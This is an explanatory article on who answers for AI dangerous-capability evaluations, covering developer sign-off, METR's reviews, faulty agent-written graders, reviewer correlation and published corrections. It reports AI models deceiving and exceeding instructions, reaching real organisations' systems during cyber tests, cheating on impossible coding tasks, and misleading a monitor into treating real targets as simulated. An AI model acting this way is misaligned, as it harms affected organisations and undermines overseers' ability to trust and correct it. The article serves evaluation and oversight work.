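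The previous version, from February 2025, gave three examples of governance bodies that might approve the company's response when a model set off an alert: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Safety Compliance Council. The leaders of some of these councils are publicly known. For example, Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company, heads the AGI Safety Council. But the list does not specify which council would decide in a given case, and the members of a council share responsibility for its decisions.

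### Where the evaluator agents fit in

None of the three companies assigns responsibility for evaluator agents' work in its published decision chain. Anthropic disclosed that agents had worked on the evaluation software for Opus 4.6, but the process it describes has no step in which someone approves that work.

OpenAI's framework comes closest, because it covers models that undermine safeguards, for example by planting weaknesses in safeguard code or colluding with the models that oversee them. If a highly capable model shows this ability or tendency, the argument for its safeguards must hold up despite it. The framework also covers sandbagging by the tested model. But these provisions concern what the tested model might do to the company's defences or its own scores, so neither covers an agent that accidentally writes a bad grading program.

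By default, whoever submits the report is responsible for it. Companies treat ordinary tools this way, so an engineer whose spreadsheet contains a wrong formula answers for the total. The rule is sensible, but it is harder to apply when the tool makes choices the engineer never considered. An agent that writes a grader decides which answers count as correct, what to do with unfinished attempts and how to treat a crash. The engineer may pass the results to a team leader without knowing about these choices, and the team leader then can't tell the chief executive about them.

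### A release that OpenAI stopped

OpenAI had to make two difficult release decisions in September 2026. On September 1, *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had met OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards, so the release depended on whether the company accepted the new ones. OpenAI accepted them and began selling GPT-6 Astra that month.

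On September 28, however, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception. According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), the model was also willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them.

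OpenAI probably gave up a valuable product when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that people expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially at tasks done without human help. That improvement would have made the model's tendency to exceed its instructions more dangerous, since such a model can do more damage when it works alone for longer.

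Safety staff at OpenAI can raise an objection that stops a release, which is good evidence that sign-off there is more than a formality. It is weaker evidence about dangerous-capability evaluations, because the objection concerned the model's behavior rather than its capabilities. But the two are connected. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment before a model with High cyber capabilities goes into large-scale internal use. To show that it meets this requirement, the company can argue, among other things, that the model reliably follows instructions. It can hardly argue this about a model that deceives people and goes beyond its assigned tasks.

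In this case, the tests also worked. They produced bad news, which reached people who had the power to act and did. If a faulty grader had scored the deceptive answers as honest, Jain would have had nothing to object to.

### The survey of 16 employees

The officers who approved Opus 4.6 had much less evidence about its research abilities. Short tests could no longer rule out that it could replace a junior remote researcher, so the officers relied mainly on staff impressions and the survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 thought the model could replace such a researcher, even with the improved tools they could expect soon.

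It was reasonable to ask them, because the job requires sustained competence over long projects, and someone who has worked with a model for weeks may notice failures that a short test would miss. Anthropic acknowledged that the assessment was difficult and subjective. It had promised to write a separate report on sabotage risks for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that its compliance with the policy would not depend on a judgement like this one. The report on Opus 4.6 came out on February 10, after the model's release.

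METR later reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. METR harshly criticized the survey used as evidence, finding that it revealed little about the level of risk because it had few participants, coarse answer options and poorly framed questions. METR also cited its own research on how badly people judge AI's effect on their work. In a trial it published in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, when the tools had actually made them 19 percent slower.

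The sample size alone is a serious limitation. If 17 percent of Anthropic's researchers had thought the model could do the job, a random sample of 16 would still include none of them about one time in twenty (0.83^16 ≈ 0.05). So even if Anthropic chose its participants at random, the survey could not rule out that roughly one colleague in six disagreed. A larger survey would reduce this uncertainty, but it would still measure only what employees believe.

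METR also objected to the argument itself. AI could greatly accelerate research well before it can replace a researcher, and that acceleration could be dangerous. Asking about full replacement would not reveal this, because an employee who had become three times as productive with the model could truthfully answer "no".

METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative answer. The statistical effect is small. If the missing response was to the question about replacement, using 15 answers instead of 16 would raise the 17 percent calculated above to about 18. But anyone who compared the summary with the original answers could have found the mistake in a few minutes, and it took an outside reviewer to find it.

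METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any important field. So Anthropic's officers were probably right about the model, but they approved it on evidence that METR considered inadequate. Even if they were right, we can't infer much from that about whether the same process would catch the next error.

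### What METR's signature covers

METR's name also appears in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, on a summary of METR's findings that Anthropic could edit before METR signed off. By signing off, METR accepted the summary as a fair account of its view. It did not endorse the rest of the card or Anthropic's decision to release the model, and it cannot vouch for evidence it did not see.

Anthropic has legitimate reasons to want to edit such a text, since a draft may contain trade secrets, details that would help an attacker, or mistakes about how the company works. But a developer with the right to edit can also suggest softer wording for a criticism. METR has some power because it can refuse to sign, but a reader who sees only the final version can't tell whether the editing removed a secret or a criticism.

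METR handled its review of the February risk report more openly. It published its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, and recommended that readers use the original. The update took account of changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the report. Anyone can compare the two to see what changed after METR first delivered its verdict. Publishing the original and updated versions of the short summaries in system cards would also take little work, though passages that have to stay confidential would be left out.

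METR's signature on the summary does not show that METR approved Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the second of its autonomy thresholds, which concerns automated research. Mowshowitz objected to that decision, pointing out that only days earlier METR had estimated that AI was accelerating research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. He thinks Anthropic's risk judgements ultimately come down to "vibes", though he also thinks they usually lead to good decisions.

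OpenAI is trying a closer arrangement. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, announced that METR, Apollo Research, the research group Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. Assessors who work on site can presumably see more than those who receive a model for a few days, but they also depend more on the company's cooperation.

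### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a danger in making one person answer for a complicated automated system. When the system fails, she argued, the blame often falls on the nearest human operator, who had little control over what happened. This protects the reputation of the system and of the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

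One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room went out whenever the system sent the signal to close the valve, even if the valve stayed open. The operators took the dark light to mean the valve was closed, and many people blamed them for the accident. Elish also discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, had a few confusing minutes to work out what was wrong.

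Suppose a manager at Tern, the invented evaluator whose agent wrote a faulty grading program, has to sign the agent's report. The report draws on 3,000 transcripts. Reading each for five minutes would take 250 hours, or more than six working weeks, and Northgate expects the report on Friday. The manager reads the summary and a dozen transcripts the agent selected, sees nothing wrong, and signs.

Much of Elish's description fits this manager, who sees the evaluation only through material the agent prepared, just as the operators at Three Mile Island saw the valve only through the light. When the hospital's lawyers ask who approved the score of 12 percent, the manager's signature is a convenient answer. They may never ask why Tern let an agent write a grader that nobody checked, or why Northgate allowed so little time.

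But unlike the pilots, the manager could have taken another week without putting anyone's life at risk. The manager could also have picked the dozen transcripts at random instead of accepting the agent's selection, which would have taken no longer. The true success rate was 70 percent, so the program had wrongly marked at least 58 of every 100 attempts as failures. The chance that 12 random transcripts would include none of those attempts is about one in 30,000, although the manager would still have had to recognise a successful attack.

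Whether a manager in this position is a crumple zone therefore depends on how much power the manager had. If Tern's contract fixed the date and anyone who asked for another week risked losing the client, the signature mostly protects the people who agreed to those terms. If the manager set the schedule and chose to delegate the grading, the manager deserves most of the blame they receive.

The same distinction applies at real developers. Anthropic's chief executive can postpone a release, so signing off on the results doesn't make the chief executive a scapegoat. An engineer who accepts an agent's code change the night before a deadline has far less control, yet investigators tracing a fault would probably find the engineer's name first.

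### Why someone should still sign

A company could respond to Elish's warning by dropping individual signatures and taking responsibility for its evaluations as a company. This would spare the manager at Tern, but it would also remove a useful pressure to check results before release. On a committee, each member can assume somebody else has looked at the grader. A person whose name will be on the result has a reason to ask where the number came from, and colleagues with doubts know whom to tell.

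A person can sign for work they didn't do. Since 2002, American law has made the chief executives and finance chiefs of listed companies personally certify their financial reports, which they do without checking every invoice. They also certify that they have evaluated the company's internal controls, which are its procedures for catching errors and fraud. Someone who signs for an evaluation run by an agent could likewise certify that people had compared the grader's marks with the transcripts.

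Signing can become a formality. A busy executive may sign whatever arrives, and a company may point to the signature to avoid harder questions. Checks that support the signature reduce the first risk, and an outside auditor may also reduce it where the law requires one. The second risk is smaller if the company remains answerable along with the person who signed.

A written statement of what the signer is accepting would also help, because "I approve this report" leaves that unclear. If the sign-off had included a statement that the research finding for Opus 4.6 rested mainly on the opinions of 16 employees, both officers would have seen how much depended on the survey, and one of them might have asked for the original answers. If the person who signs the findings cannot postpone the release, someone who can should sign as well.

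## What a signer has to check

A signature on a result is informative only if the signer would probably have refused to sign a wrong one. The manager at Tern would have signed for a score of 70 percent as readily as for 12 percent, so Northgate learned nothing about the score from the signature. People who sign for agents' work can make their signatures more informative by reading a sample of transcripts, adding a second AI reviewer, planting errors to see how many the reviewers catch, and reproducing the results the decision depends on. Simple arithmetic shows how much each check can help.

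### Reading a sample of transcripts

Random sampling works well when a fault is common. If a grader has mismarked 5 percent of all runs, a random sample of 59 transcripts has a 95 percent chance of including at least one mismarked run (0.95^59 ≈ 0.05). If a careful reader finds nothing wrong in 300, the fault rate is probably below 1 percent.

Rare faults are another matter. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model could have reached the internet. It found six in which a Claude model had gained access to real organisations' systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Suppose someone had looked for these runs by reading a random fraction f of the transcripts. The chance of missing any one of them is 1 − f, so the chance of missing all six is about (1 − f)^6. For a 95 percent chance of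 seeing at least one:

(1 − f)^6 = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 0.39

That is about 55,400 transcripts. Reading them at five minutes each would take one person more than two years of full-time work. A sample of 1,000 would take about two weeks and have only a 4 percent chance of including any of the six.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the reader recognises every harmful run on sight. A reader who recognises only half of them would have to read 79 percent of the transcripts. Irregular, a firm that runs cybersecurity evaluations for AI developers, says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that such incidents usually occur late in a run, often after hundreds of turns. Someone who skims the opening would therefore miss most of them. The six are also only the ones Anthropic had found by July. It found another incident in August, and its full search covered roughly 481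 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

Sampling alone therefore can't be relied on to find rare faults, and a targeted search has a better chance. For example, a program can list every run that contacted an outside address, and people can read only those. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) also suggests reading runs that succeeded in suspiciously few steps, runs that nearly reached a limit, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easier ones.

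Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) that a search for rare, serious events should aim above all to avoid misses, since a person can easily discard a few false alarms. In cybersecurity there may be far more than a few because, as Irregular notes, most monitoring tools flag the hacking that the test asks for. Reviewers who see many false alarms may start to dismiss real ones. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that people dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives.

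Targeted reading can also uncover faults that make a model look weak. Kirgis and colleagues examined τ-Bench Airline, a customer-service test, looking for tasks that almost every agent failed and that the more capable agents failed relatively often. AI judges assessed whether the answers deserved to fail, and the researchers then checked each task by hand. Half of the 50 tasks had errors or ambiguities. Removing them raised the average share of tasks that agents completed on all five attempts from 20.8 to 40.0 percent. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, faults on that scale could easily hide a danger.

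### Adding a second AI reviewer

An AI reviewer can read all the transcripts, and a second one can look for what the first missed. How much the second adds depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each misses a share p of the errors, and their misses have a correlation of r. At r = 0 their misses are unrelated, and at r = 1 they miss exactly the same errors. The share that both miss is:

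p² + r × p × (1 − p)

Here p² is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the rest comes from shared weaknesses. If each reviewer misses 10 percent of errors, the share that both miss is 1 percent at r = 0, 5.5 percent at r = 0.5, and 10 percent at r = 1, where the second reviewer catches nothing that the first missed.

Reviewers from the same model family may be near the high end because they have learned from much of the same data, often by the same methods, and so may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed at random. For two closely related Llama models, the figure was 97 percent.

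A reviewer model from another company may still miss the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two responses was better and compared their verdicts with trusted answers. The average correlation between the errors of a GPT, a Claude and a Grok model was 0.56, compared with 0.42 among three Gemini models. If two reviewers each miss 10 percent of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.56, about 6 percent of errors will get past both.

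The lowest correlation, 0.07, was between these leading models and much smaller open-weight ones (models that anyone can download). The small models were wrong about a third of the time, but about different things. If one reviewer misses 10 percent of errors and the other misses 34 percent, a correlation of 0.07 means both miss about 4.4 percent. So the weaker reviewer would catch more of what the first missed than a second leading model would, although it would probably also raise many more false alarms.

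These correlations are averages and come from comparing pairs of responses, so they are only a rough guide to how well reviewers would find faults in an evaluation. Hossain and colleagues trained two versions of the same small model that differed only in their random starting point, and their errors had a correlation of only 0.36 to 0.39, so near-identical reviewers can evidently make different mistakes. But both will tend to miss an error that comes from a false belief they share, and comparing their answers won't reveal it. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) makes the related point that a consistent shared error leaves no contradiction for a check to detect.

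Adding more reviewers of the same kind soon stops helping. Hossain and colleagues estimate that n judges are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, where r is the average correlation between judges. With a correlation of 0.56, three judges are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, and adding more at the same correlation would never raise that above 1.8. A report that three models agreed may therefore offer little more assurance than a single model's judgment.

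A reviewer that is weaker than the tested model can also underrate it. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others, it underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong. Developers often grade a new model with an older one, so this bias could hide a dangerous capability. An answer key written and checked by experts reduces the risk.

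The signer also needs some evidence for p, since 10 percent is only an assumption. The UK AI Security Institute describes a joint test in which AI judges disagreed with human annotators about the safety of roughly 23 percent of one model's runs and 28 percent of another's. The judges were more lenient than the annotators in most languages.

### Planting errors

One way to estimate p is to plant known errors in copies of the code and transcripts and give them to the reviewers without revealing where the errors are. If the reviewers catch 17 of 20, the estimated detection rate is 85 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 62 to 97 percent. They might therefore be missing anywhere from 3 to 38 percent of such errors. Even catching all 20 would be consistent with a miss rate of up to 17 percent. If they caught 170 of 200, the interval would narrow to roughly 79 to 90 percent.

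Planting more errors makes the estimate more precise but no more representative. People can plant only the kinds of errors they have thought of, and these may be easier to find than real ones. Dubois and colleagues note that AI tools for scanning transcripts do better with explicit signs of misconduct than with subtle ones. Real errors have also survived whatever tests the agent and the engineers ran before the review. If another agent invents the planted errors, it will choose mistakes it recognises as mistakes, so the exercise won't test the false beliefs it shares with the reviewers.

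A scanner can score well even when its definition of what to look for has a gap. Dubois and colleagues built one to find runs in which a model had refused a task, and it agreed with a researcher's labels 99 percent of the time. When they looked through the results, they noticed that some models gave up and claimed the task was unsolvable. The definition of a refusal had not clearly covered this, so they had to rewrite it.

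A better test would reuse real errors from past evaluations. Kirgis and colleagues list a scoring bug in METR's software tasks that understated one Claude model's performance by 16 percent, and overly strict marking in another benchmark that understated a different model's by 17 percent. A team could put faults like these back into a copy of its code and see whether the reviewers notice. Many of the faults should lower the score, since those are the ones that lead to missed dangers. The team also has to repeat the test when it changes the reviewing model, because the new model may respond differently to the same instructions.

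### Repeating the results that matter

Nobody can repeat a whole evaluation for every signature, but a decision usually depends on a few results. The signer can find them by asking which scores, if badly wrong, would change the decision. At Northgate, the only such score was the 12 percent for hacking.

Rerunning the test with the same code would have given Tern roughly 12 percent again, because the fault was in the grading program. An independent rerun needs a new grader, written from the task description by someone who hasn't seen the original. Tern could have applied such a grader to the saved transcripts without running the model again, and the error would have been obvious. But rescoring can't reveal that the harness lacked a tool or cut the model off too early. Someone has to run the tested model in a different harness to find those faults.

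Large errors can be detected this way with few attempts. If a model succeeds 70 percent of the time, there is only about a 1 percent chance that it will succeed three times or fewer in ten new attempts, and a person could grade those ten by hand. Small differences take many more attempts to detect. An evaluator would need about 1,600 attempts at each rate to tell 45 percent from 50 percent with reasonable reliability. If a decision depends on a gap that small, it makes more sense to assume that the model may have crossed the threshold.

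Before paying for any rerun, the evaluator should confirm that the tasks are solvable. Anthropic now asks this of organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, because a model facing an impossible task is more likely to go outside the limits of the exercise to look for a way around it. The check also keeps impossible tasks from lowering the score.

### What the record has to hold

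All of these checks depend on the records the evaluation team kept. The records should identify the exact version of every evaluator agent and the work it did. If someone later finds a weakness in that version, the developer can look up which evaluations it may have affected. The records should also contain each agent's instructions, including any deadline that might have led it to stop early.

For each change to the code, the record should show whether a person or an agent wrote it and name the person who approved it. It should also include discarded runs and why they were discarded. Without this information, a signer can't tell a typical result from a lucky one. If chance alone typically moves a score by five points in either direction, an agent that runs the test ten times and reports only the lowest score will understate the model's ability by nearly eight points on average.

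Existing standards cover some of this. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed 28 criteria for what developers should publish about chemical and biological benchmarks, after consultation with 23 experts. They cover the threat, the grading, how the model's ability was drawn out, the scores, the human comparison and the interpretation. If a model did the grading, the developer should identify it, describe any modifications and report whether anyone compared its grades with those of people or another grader.

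STREAM assesses only the quality of reporting, so a badly flawed evaluation could meet every criterion if the developer described it fully. This limit is reasonable for a public standard, because readers can't judge a flaw they don't know about. But a signer inside the company needs more than a well-described test. The signer can also see material that STREAM lets developers withhold because it would be unsafe to publish, provided they show it to an independent party.

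The most relevant official guidance is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, issued in July 2026 by ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It builds on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft from NIST, the American standards agency. The Network advises outside evaluators to keep full logs of the tested model's work and any AI judge's decisions. It also advises them to check a representative sample of the judge's marks against human judgements and, when they find a fault, to consider whether to rerun the affected parts.

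| What the record should hold | McCaslin and colleagues (STREAM) | International Network |
|---|---|---|
| Version of each evaluator agent | Only for an agent that grades | Scoring settings, but no general rule for evaluator agents |
| Instructions to the agent | A description of the grader's instructions and an example prompt | Prompt templates and logs of the judge's work |
| Code changes and who approved them | Not covered | The exact version of the code, but not who approved it |
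| Discarded runs | The number of runs behind the published figures | Settings tried and discarded, with labels separating debugging runs from final ones |

Both documents treat AI mainly as the thing under test or as a grader, and neither sets out what to record about an agent that writes the harness or analyses the results. An investigator can use an exact code version to look up the history of changes, but that history may show only an engineer's name if the agent worked through the engineer's account. The Network excludes tests of AI agents from its formal scope, although it notes that many of its practices apply to them.

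### Finding the time

Irregular typically has about 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, which involves at least thousands of simulations across several models. That leaves little time for checks. Four people working eight-hour days for three days have 96 hours between them. If a long transcript takes 20 minutes to read, 300 of them would take 100 hours. Reading 59 chosen at random would take about 20 hours. If none of those were faulty, the team could be fairly confident that fewer than 5 percent of all runs were faulty, but not that fewer than 1 percent were.

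The evaluator can do some of the work before the model arrives. The tasks usually exist already, so it can confirm that they are solvable, write the second grader and prepare the planted errors. Irregular plans to work with its customers on a clearer process for documenting each test's setup and assumptions, which would also save time later. The evaluator can't read the new transcripts or repeat the decisive results until the runs are finished.

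Another objection is that the money would be better spent on more runs. Having a leading model read very long transcripts several times is expensive, and its conclusions may need checking too. Kirgis and colleagues reply that reading for one specific behaviour is much easier than doing a long task, and that reading a few transcripts closely is more useful than adding runs. They would clearly be right in Tern's case, since another 3,000 runs through the faulty grader would only have made the 12 percent look more certain. Their argument is weaker when nobody knows which behaviour to look for.

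Even efficient checks may not fit into two or three days. McCaslin and colleagues warn that teams often conduct and review these evaluations under intense time pressure, which makes errors more likely. One of their criteria is that developers state how long they allowed for interpreting the results before deployment. A developer that had to disclose a very short period might decide to allow more time.

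SecureBio had a different turnaround from the one Irregular describes, with 18 days between receiving GPT-6.2 Astra and submitting its final report. An outside evaluator can ask for more time, but the developer decides when to release the model. If the checks can't be finished before the planned release, the developer can postpone it or apply the stricter safeguards until the evaluator has finished. The record should show who set the deadline, whether the evaluator asked for more time, and which checks remained undone when the signer accepted the result.

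## How a wrong result is found, traced and corrected

Anthropic's July 2026 search for evaluation runs that had reached the internet was incomplete. The company used an AI agent for the search because there were too many transcripts for people to read and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The search covered about 141,000 runs, and the company reported three incidents. In a later assessment of those incidents, Anthropic (2026) reported that the search had missed a set of transcripts in which models also had internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August while assembling files to share with METR. The missing set contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 had attacked outside systems.

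This is the best-documented mistake so far in a review that relied on an AI agent. The July result showed no sign of it, because a transcript that the search misses produces no warning, just like a harmless one.

### The larger search

Anthropic began its review on July 23, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and identified the three incidents the next day. On July 27 it contacted the affected organisations and Irregular, which had built the evaluations, and on July 30 it published its account. In it, Anthropic dated the earliest incidents to April, but the one it had missed happened in January.

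For the rerun, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as before. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, along with transcripts from training environments, subagents (agents started by another agent to do part of its work), and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 percent, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

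The rerun was also safer because it searched the transcripts for traces of contact, whatever anyone believed about the setup. In July, Anthropic had looked at runs in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. But the incidents happened because Anthropic and Irregular were wrong about which machines had internet access, so a list based on their beliefs could easily miss affected runs for the same reason.

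Finding the four known incidents again is only weak evidence that the search would have found a fifth. Four successes out of four are statistically consistent with a search that misses up to 60 percent of incidents, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. A transcript can also mislead an AI reader. Anthropic's tests on the three incidents it had studied in depth showed that its newer offline monitors would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the systems under attack as simulated. Anthropic could better estimate the share of incidents the search misses by planting a few dozen altered copies of the known ones.

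METR may provide an outside check. Its agreement with Anthropic runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend, and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Employees may also share confidential information with METR's investigators.

### Who missed the transcripts

Anthropic attributes the gap to its reliance on an agentic search, but that doesn't establish whether the agent or the people who wrote its instructions made the mistake. The agent may have overlooked the transcripts even though staff had told it where to look, or its instructions may have left out that location. An investigator would need the instructions and a log of where the agent looked to tell which happened.

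The people who published the result had not made sure that the list of transcripts was complete. All four incidents occurred in evaluations that Irregular had built, so comparing the agent's list with a list of every run of those evaluations would probably have exposed the gap, without anyone having to read a transcript.

Anthropic had good reason to hurry, because the two organisations it had reached by July 30 had not noticed the intrusions and needed to know at once. But it could have warned the victims on July 27 and taken another week to check the search before publishing the number of incidents. Anthropic did warn readers that its post reflected its current understanding and might change. If the agent did overlook the transcripts, that would help explain the error, but Anthropic still decided to publish the count without checking it.

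Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", in keeping with a blameless postmortem culture. Such a postmortem looks for the causes of a failure without punishing individuals, so that people will speak openly about what they did. This probably helps a company find faults, but it is less useful to an outsider who wants to know which decision went wrong and who made it.

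### Corrections in system cards

Anthropic often lists corrections in a changelog at the front of a system card. Most fix typos or labels, but a few affect what a reader would conclude.

One of these concerned a test called Impossible Tasks, which gives a model programming jobs that it can't properly complete, for example because a test of its code contains a bug. The model can report the problem, or it can cheat by writing the expected answer into the program. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that when a prompt told the models not to cheat, Claude Opus 4 still cheated 5 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated 10 percent of the time. The correct figures were 19 percent for Opus 4 and 7 percent for Sonnet 4. Anthropic published them on August 5, in a document about a later model, and corrected the original system card on September 2.

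The correction reversed the order of the two models, but Anthropic left the old conclusion in the caption under the table. According to the caption, Opus 4 performs better with the prompt and may be "more steerable" than Sonnet 4, and the prompt reduces cheating by a factor of more than 9 for Opus 4 and 4.5 for Sonnet 4. With the new figures, those factors are about 2.7 and 7.3. Apparently someone replaced the numbers without rereading the sentences that depended on them. In a footnote, Anthropic acknowledges an error in the original figure for Opus 4 but doesn't say what caused it or who found it.

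Other mistakes took much less time to fix. One day after publishing the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic removed a quotation from Opus 4.6 that it had credited to Mythos Preview. It also updated its summary of an outside group's findings to match the latest version of the group's report. A misattributed quotation does little harm by itself, but the same confusion in a table of results could attach one model's score to another.

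Something like that seems to have happened with Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on a research test. Anthropic gave it in the model's card as 16.53, exactly the published score of Opus 4.5, but the original analysis had produced 22.33. Anthropic pointed out the misprint in June 2026, in the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Anthropic also corrected a statement about training in the card for Opus 4.5. It had reported training the model on only the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning benchmark, but it had used a reshuffled mixture of the public training and test sets. A figure in the card showed scores on the public test set, and the model had probably trained on some of those questions. Anthropic replaced the figure with scores on questions it had not used for training. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, such an error would make a model look more dangerous than it is.

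### Rerunning a faulty test

Anthropic noticed the Sonnet 4.6 misprint while correcting a more serious fault in the same test, in which a model tries to make a small language model train faster. The company used the test as evidence on whether its models could automate AI research. Training time depends partly on the computer's processor, but nobody had specified which type to use, so each run used whatever the system assigned.

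The fault affected every earlier run of the test, including those of Opus 4 in May 2025. In June 2026, Anthropic reran the test on ten models, using a single processor type and about 30 trials per model. Most of the earlier models scored higher than before. Sonnet 4.6's speedup rose by 59 percent, from 22.33 to 35.52, and Opus 4.7's by 46 percent, while Opus 4.5's hardly changed. So the fault had mostly made models look weaker than they were, which can cause an evaluation to miss a danger.

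Anthropic's conclusions held after the correction, but partly by luck. Anthropic treats a speedup above 4 as equivalent to four to eight hours of human work, and the correction moved no model across that threshold. Opus 4 came closest, rising from 2.99 to 3.95 in the rerun. The newer models were already far above the threshold, and Anthropic had stopped using the test to rule out dangerous research abilities.

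The corrected table gives Mythos Preview's previously published score as 42.42, but the model's April card gives 51.91. Anthropic does not explain the difference. The rerun raised the score by 43 percent from the first figure, but by 17 percent from the April one.

The rerun also produced a low score that, taken alone, would have made Opus 4.8 look like a weaker model. It averaged a speedup of 32.64, compared with 50.67 for Opus 4.7. The transcripts showed that Opus 4.8 usually stopped after one round of further improvements. Its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best, so Anthropic concluded that it probably had the ability but used it less consistently.

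Anthropic had found a different fault while testing Mythos Preview. Its software limited models to 200,000 tokens of context, the text a model can take in at once, even when they could handle a million. Anthropic reran the tests for Opus 4.6 and reported that its earlier conclusions still held. An automated check also looks for technical problems and cheating in every transcript, and people reviewed all the highest-scoring runs by hand. The manual review protects against scores that are too high, but broken tests usually produce low scores, so it would make sense to review some of the lowest-scoring runs by hand as well.

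### Corrections at METR, Epoch AI and OpenAI

METR has corrected its best-known measure, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model can complete half the time. METR prioritizes measuring models when the result will help assess the risks of AI acting autonomously. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR publishes the estimates, logs a correction on March 3, 2026, about a year after the first estimates. The correction lowered some recent models' time horizons by up to 20 percent.

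The mistake was in the analysis. METR (2026) explains that it models the chance that an AI model completes a task as:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. METR meant to choose the values of h and β that best fitted the model's results, but its software also subtracted a penalty of β², which favoured shallow curves. The strongest models succeed at most of METR's tasks, so their curves fall to 50 percent only near the longest tasks in the data. A shallower curve reaches 50 percent at a longer task length, so the penalty made these models' estimated time horizons too long.

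METR then tested how much its other choices mattered, focusing on Opus 4.6, which had the longest time horizon. Excluding publicly available tasks cut its horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Treating every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task lowered recent models' horizons by 10 to 15 percent. METR also changed the data so that Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved the model's record but reduced its horizon from 12 hours to 9, because its occasional failures on easy tasks had made the curve too shallow.

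These results suggest that METR had a larger source of uncertainty than the March mistake. The margin of error was often a factor of two in either direction, mainly because there are only about 230 tasks and the estimate depends heavily on which ones METR includes. The correction took little work because METR could reanalyse the saved results, whereas new measurements usually take at least one to two weeks.

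In June 2026, more than a year after launching the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, released a second version to correct errors in the questions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones across the whole benchmark. Together they make up about 42 percent of the original problems, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI's FrontierMath Audit Found Errors in 42% of Problems*, which reports that AI helped with the audit. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* notes that models' scores rose and their ranking stayed broadly similar. FrontierMath doesn't test for dangerous capabilities, but it shows that even a benchmark written by specialists can understate models' abilities for a long time, and that AI can help find the errors.

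OpenAI, like Anthropic, had to add to its first report of an incident. In July 2026 it disclosed that its models had entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. As it continued its review, it found that accounts on four publicly available services were also affected, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Both companies' first counts were too low, so it would be sensible to treat any early count as a minimum.

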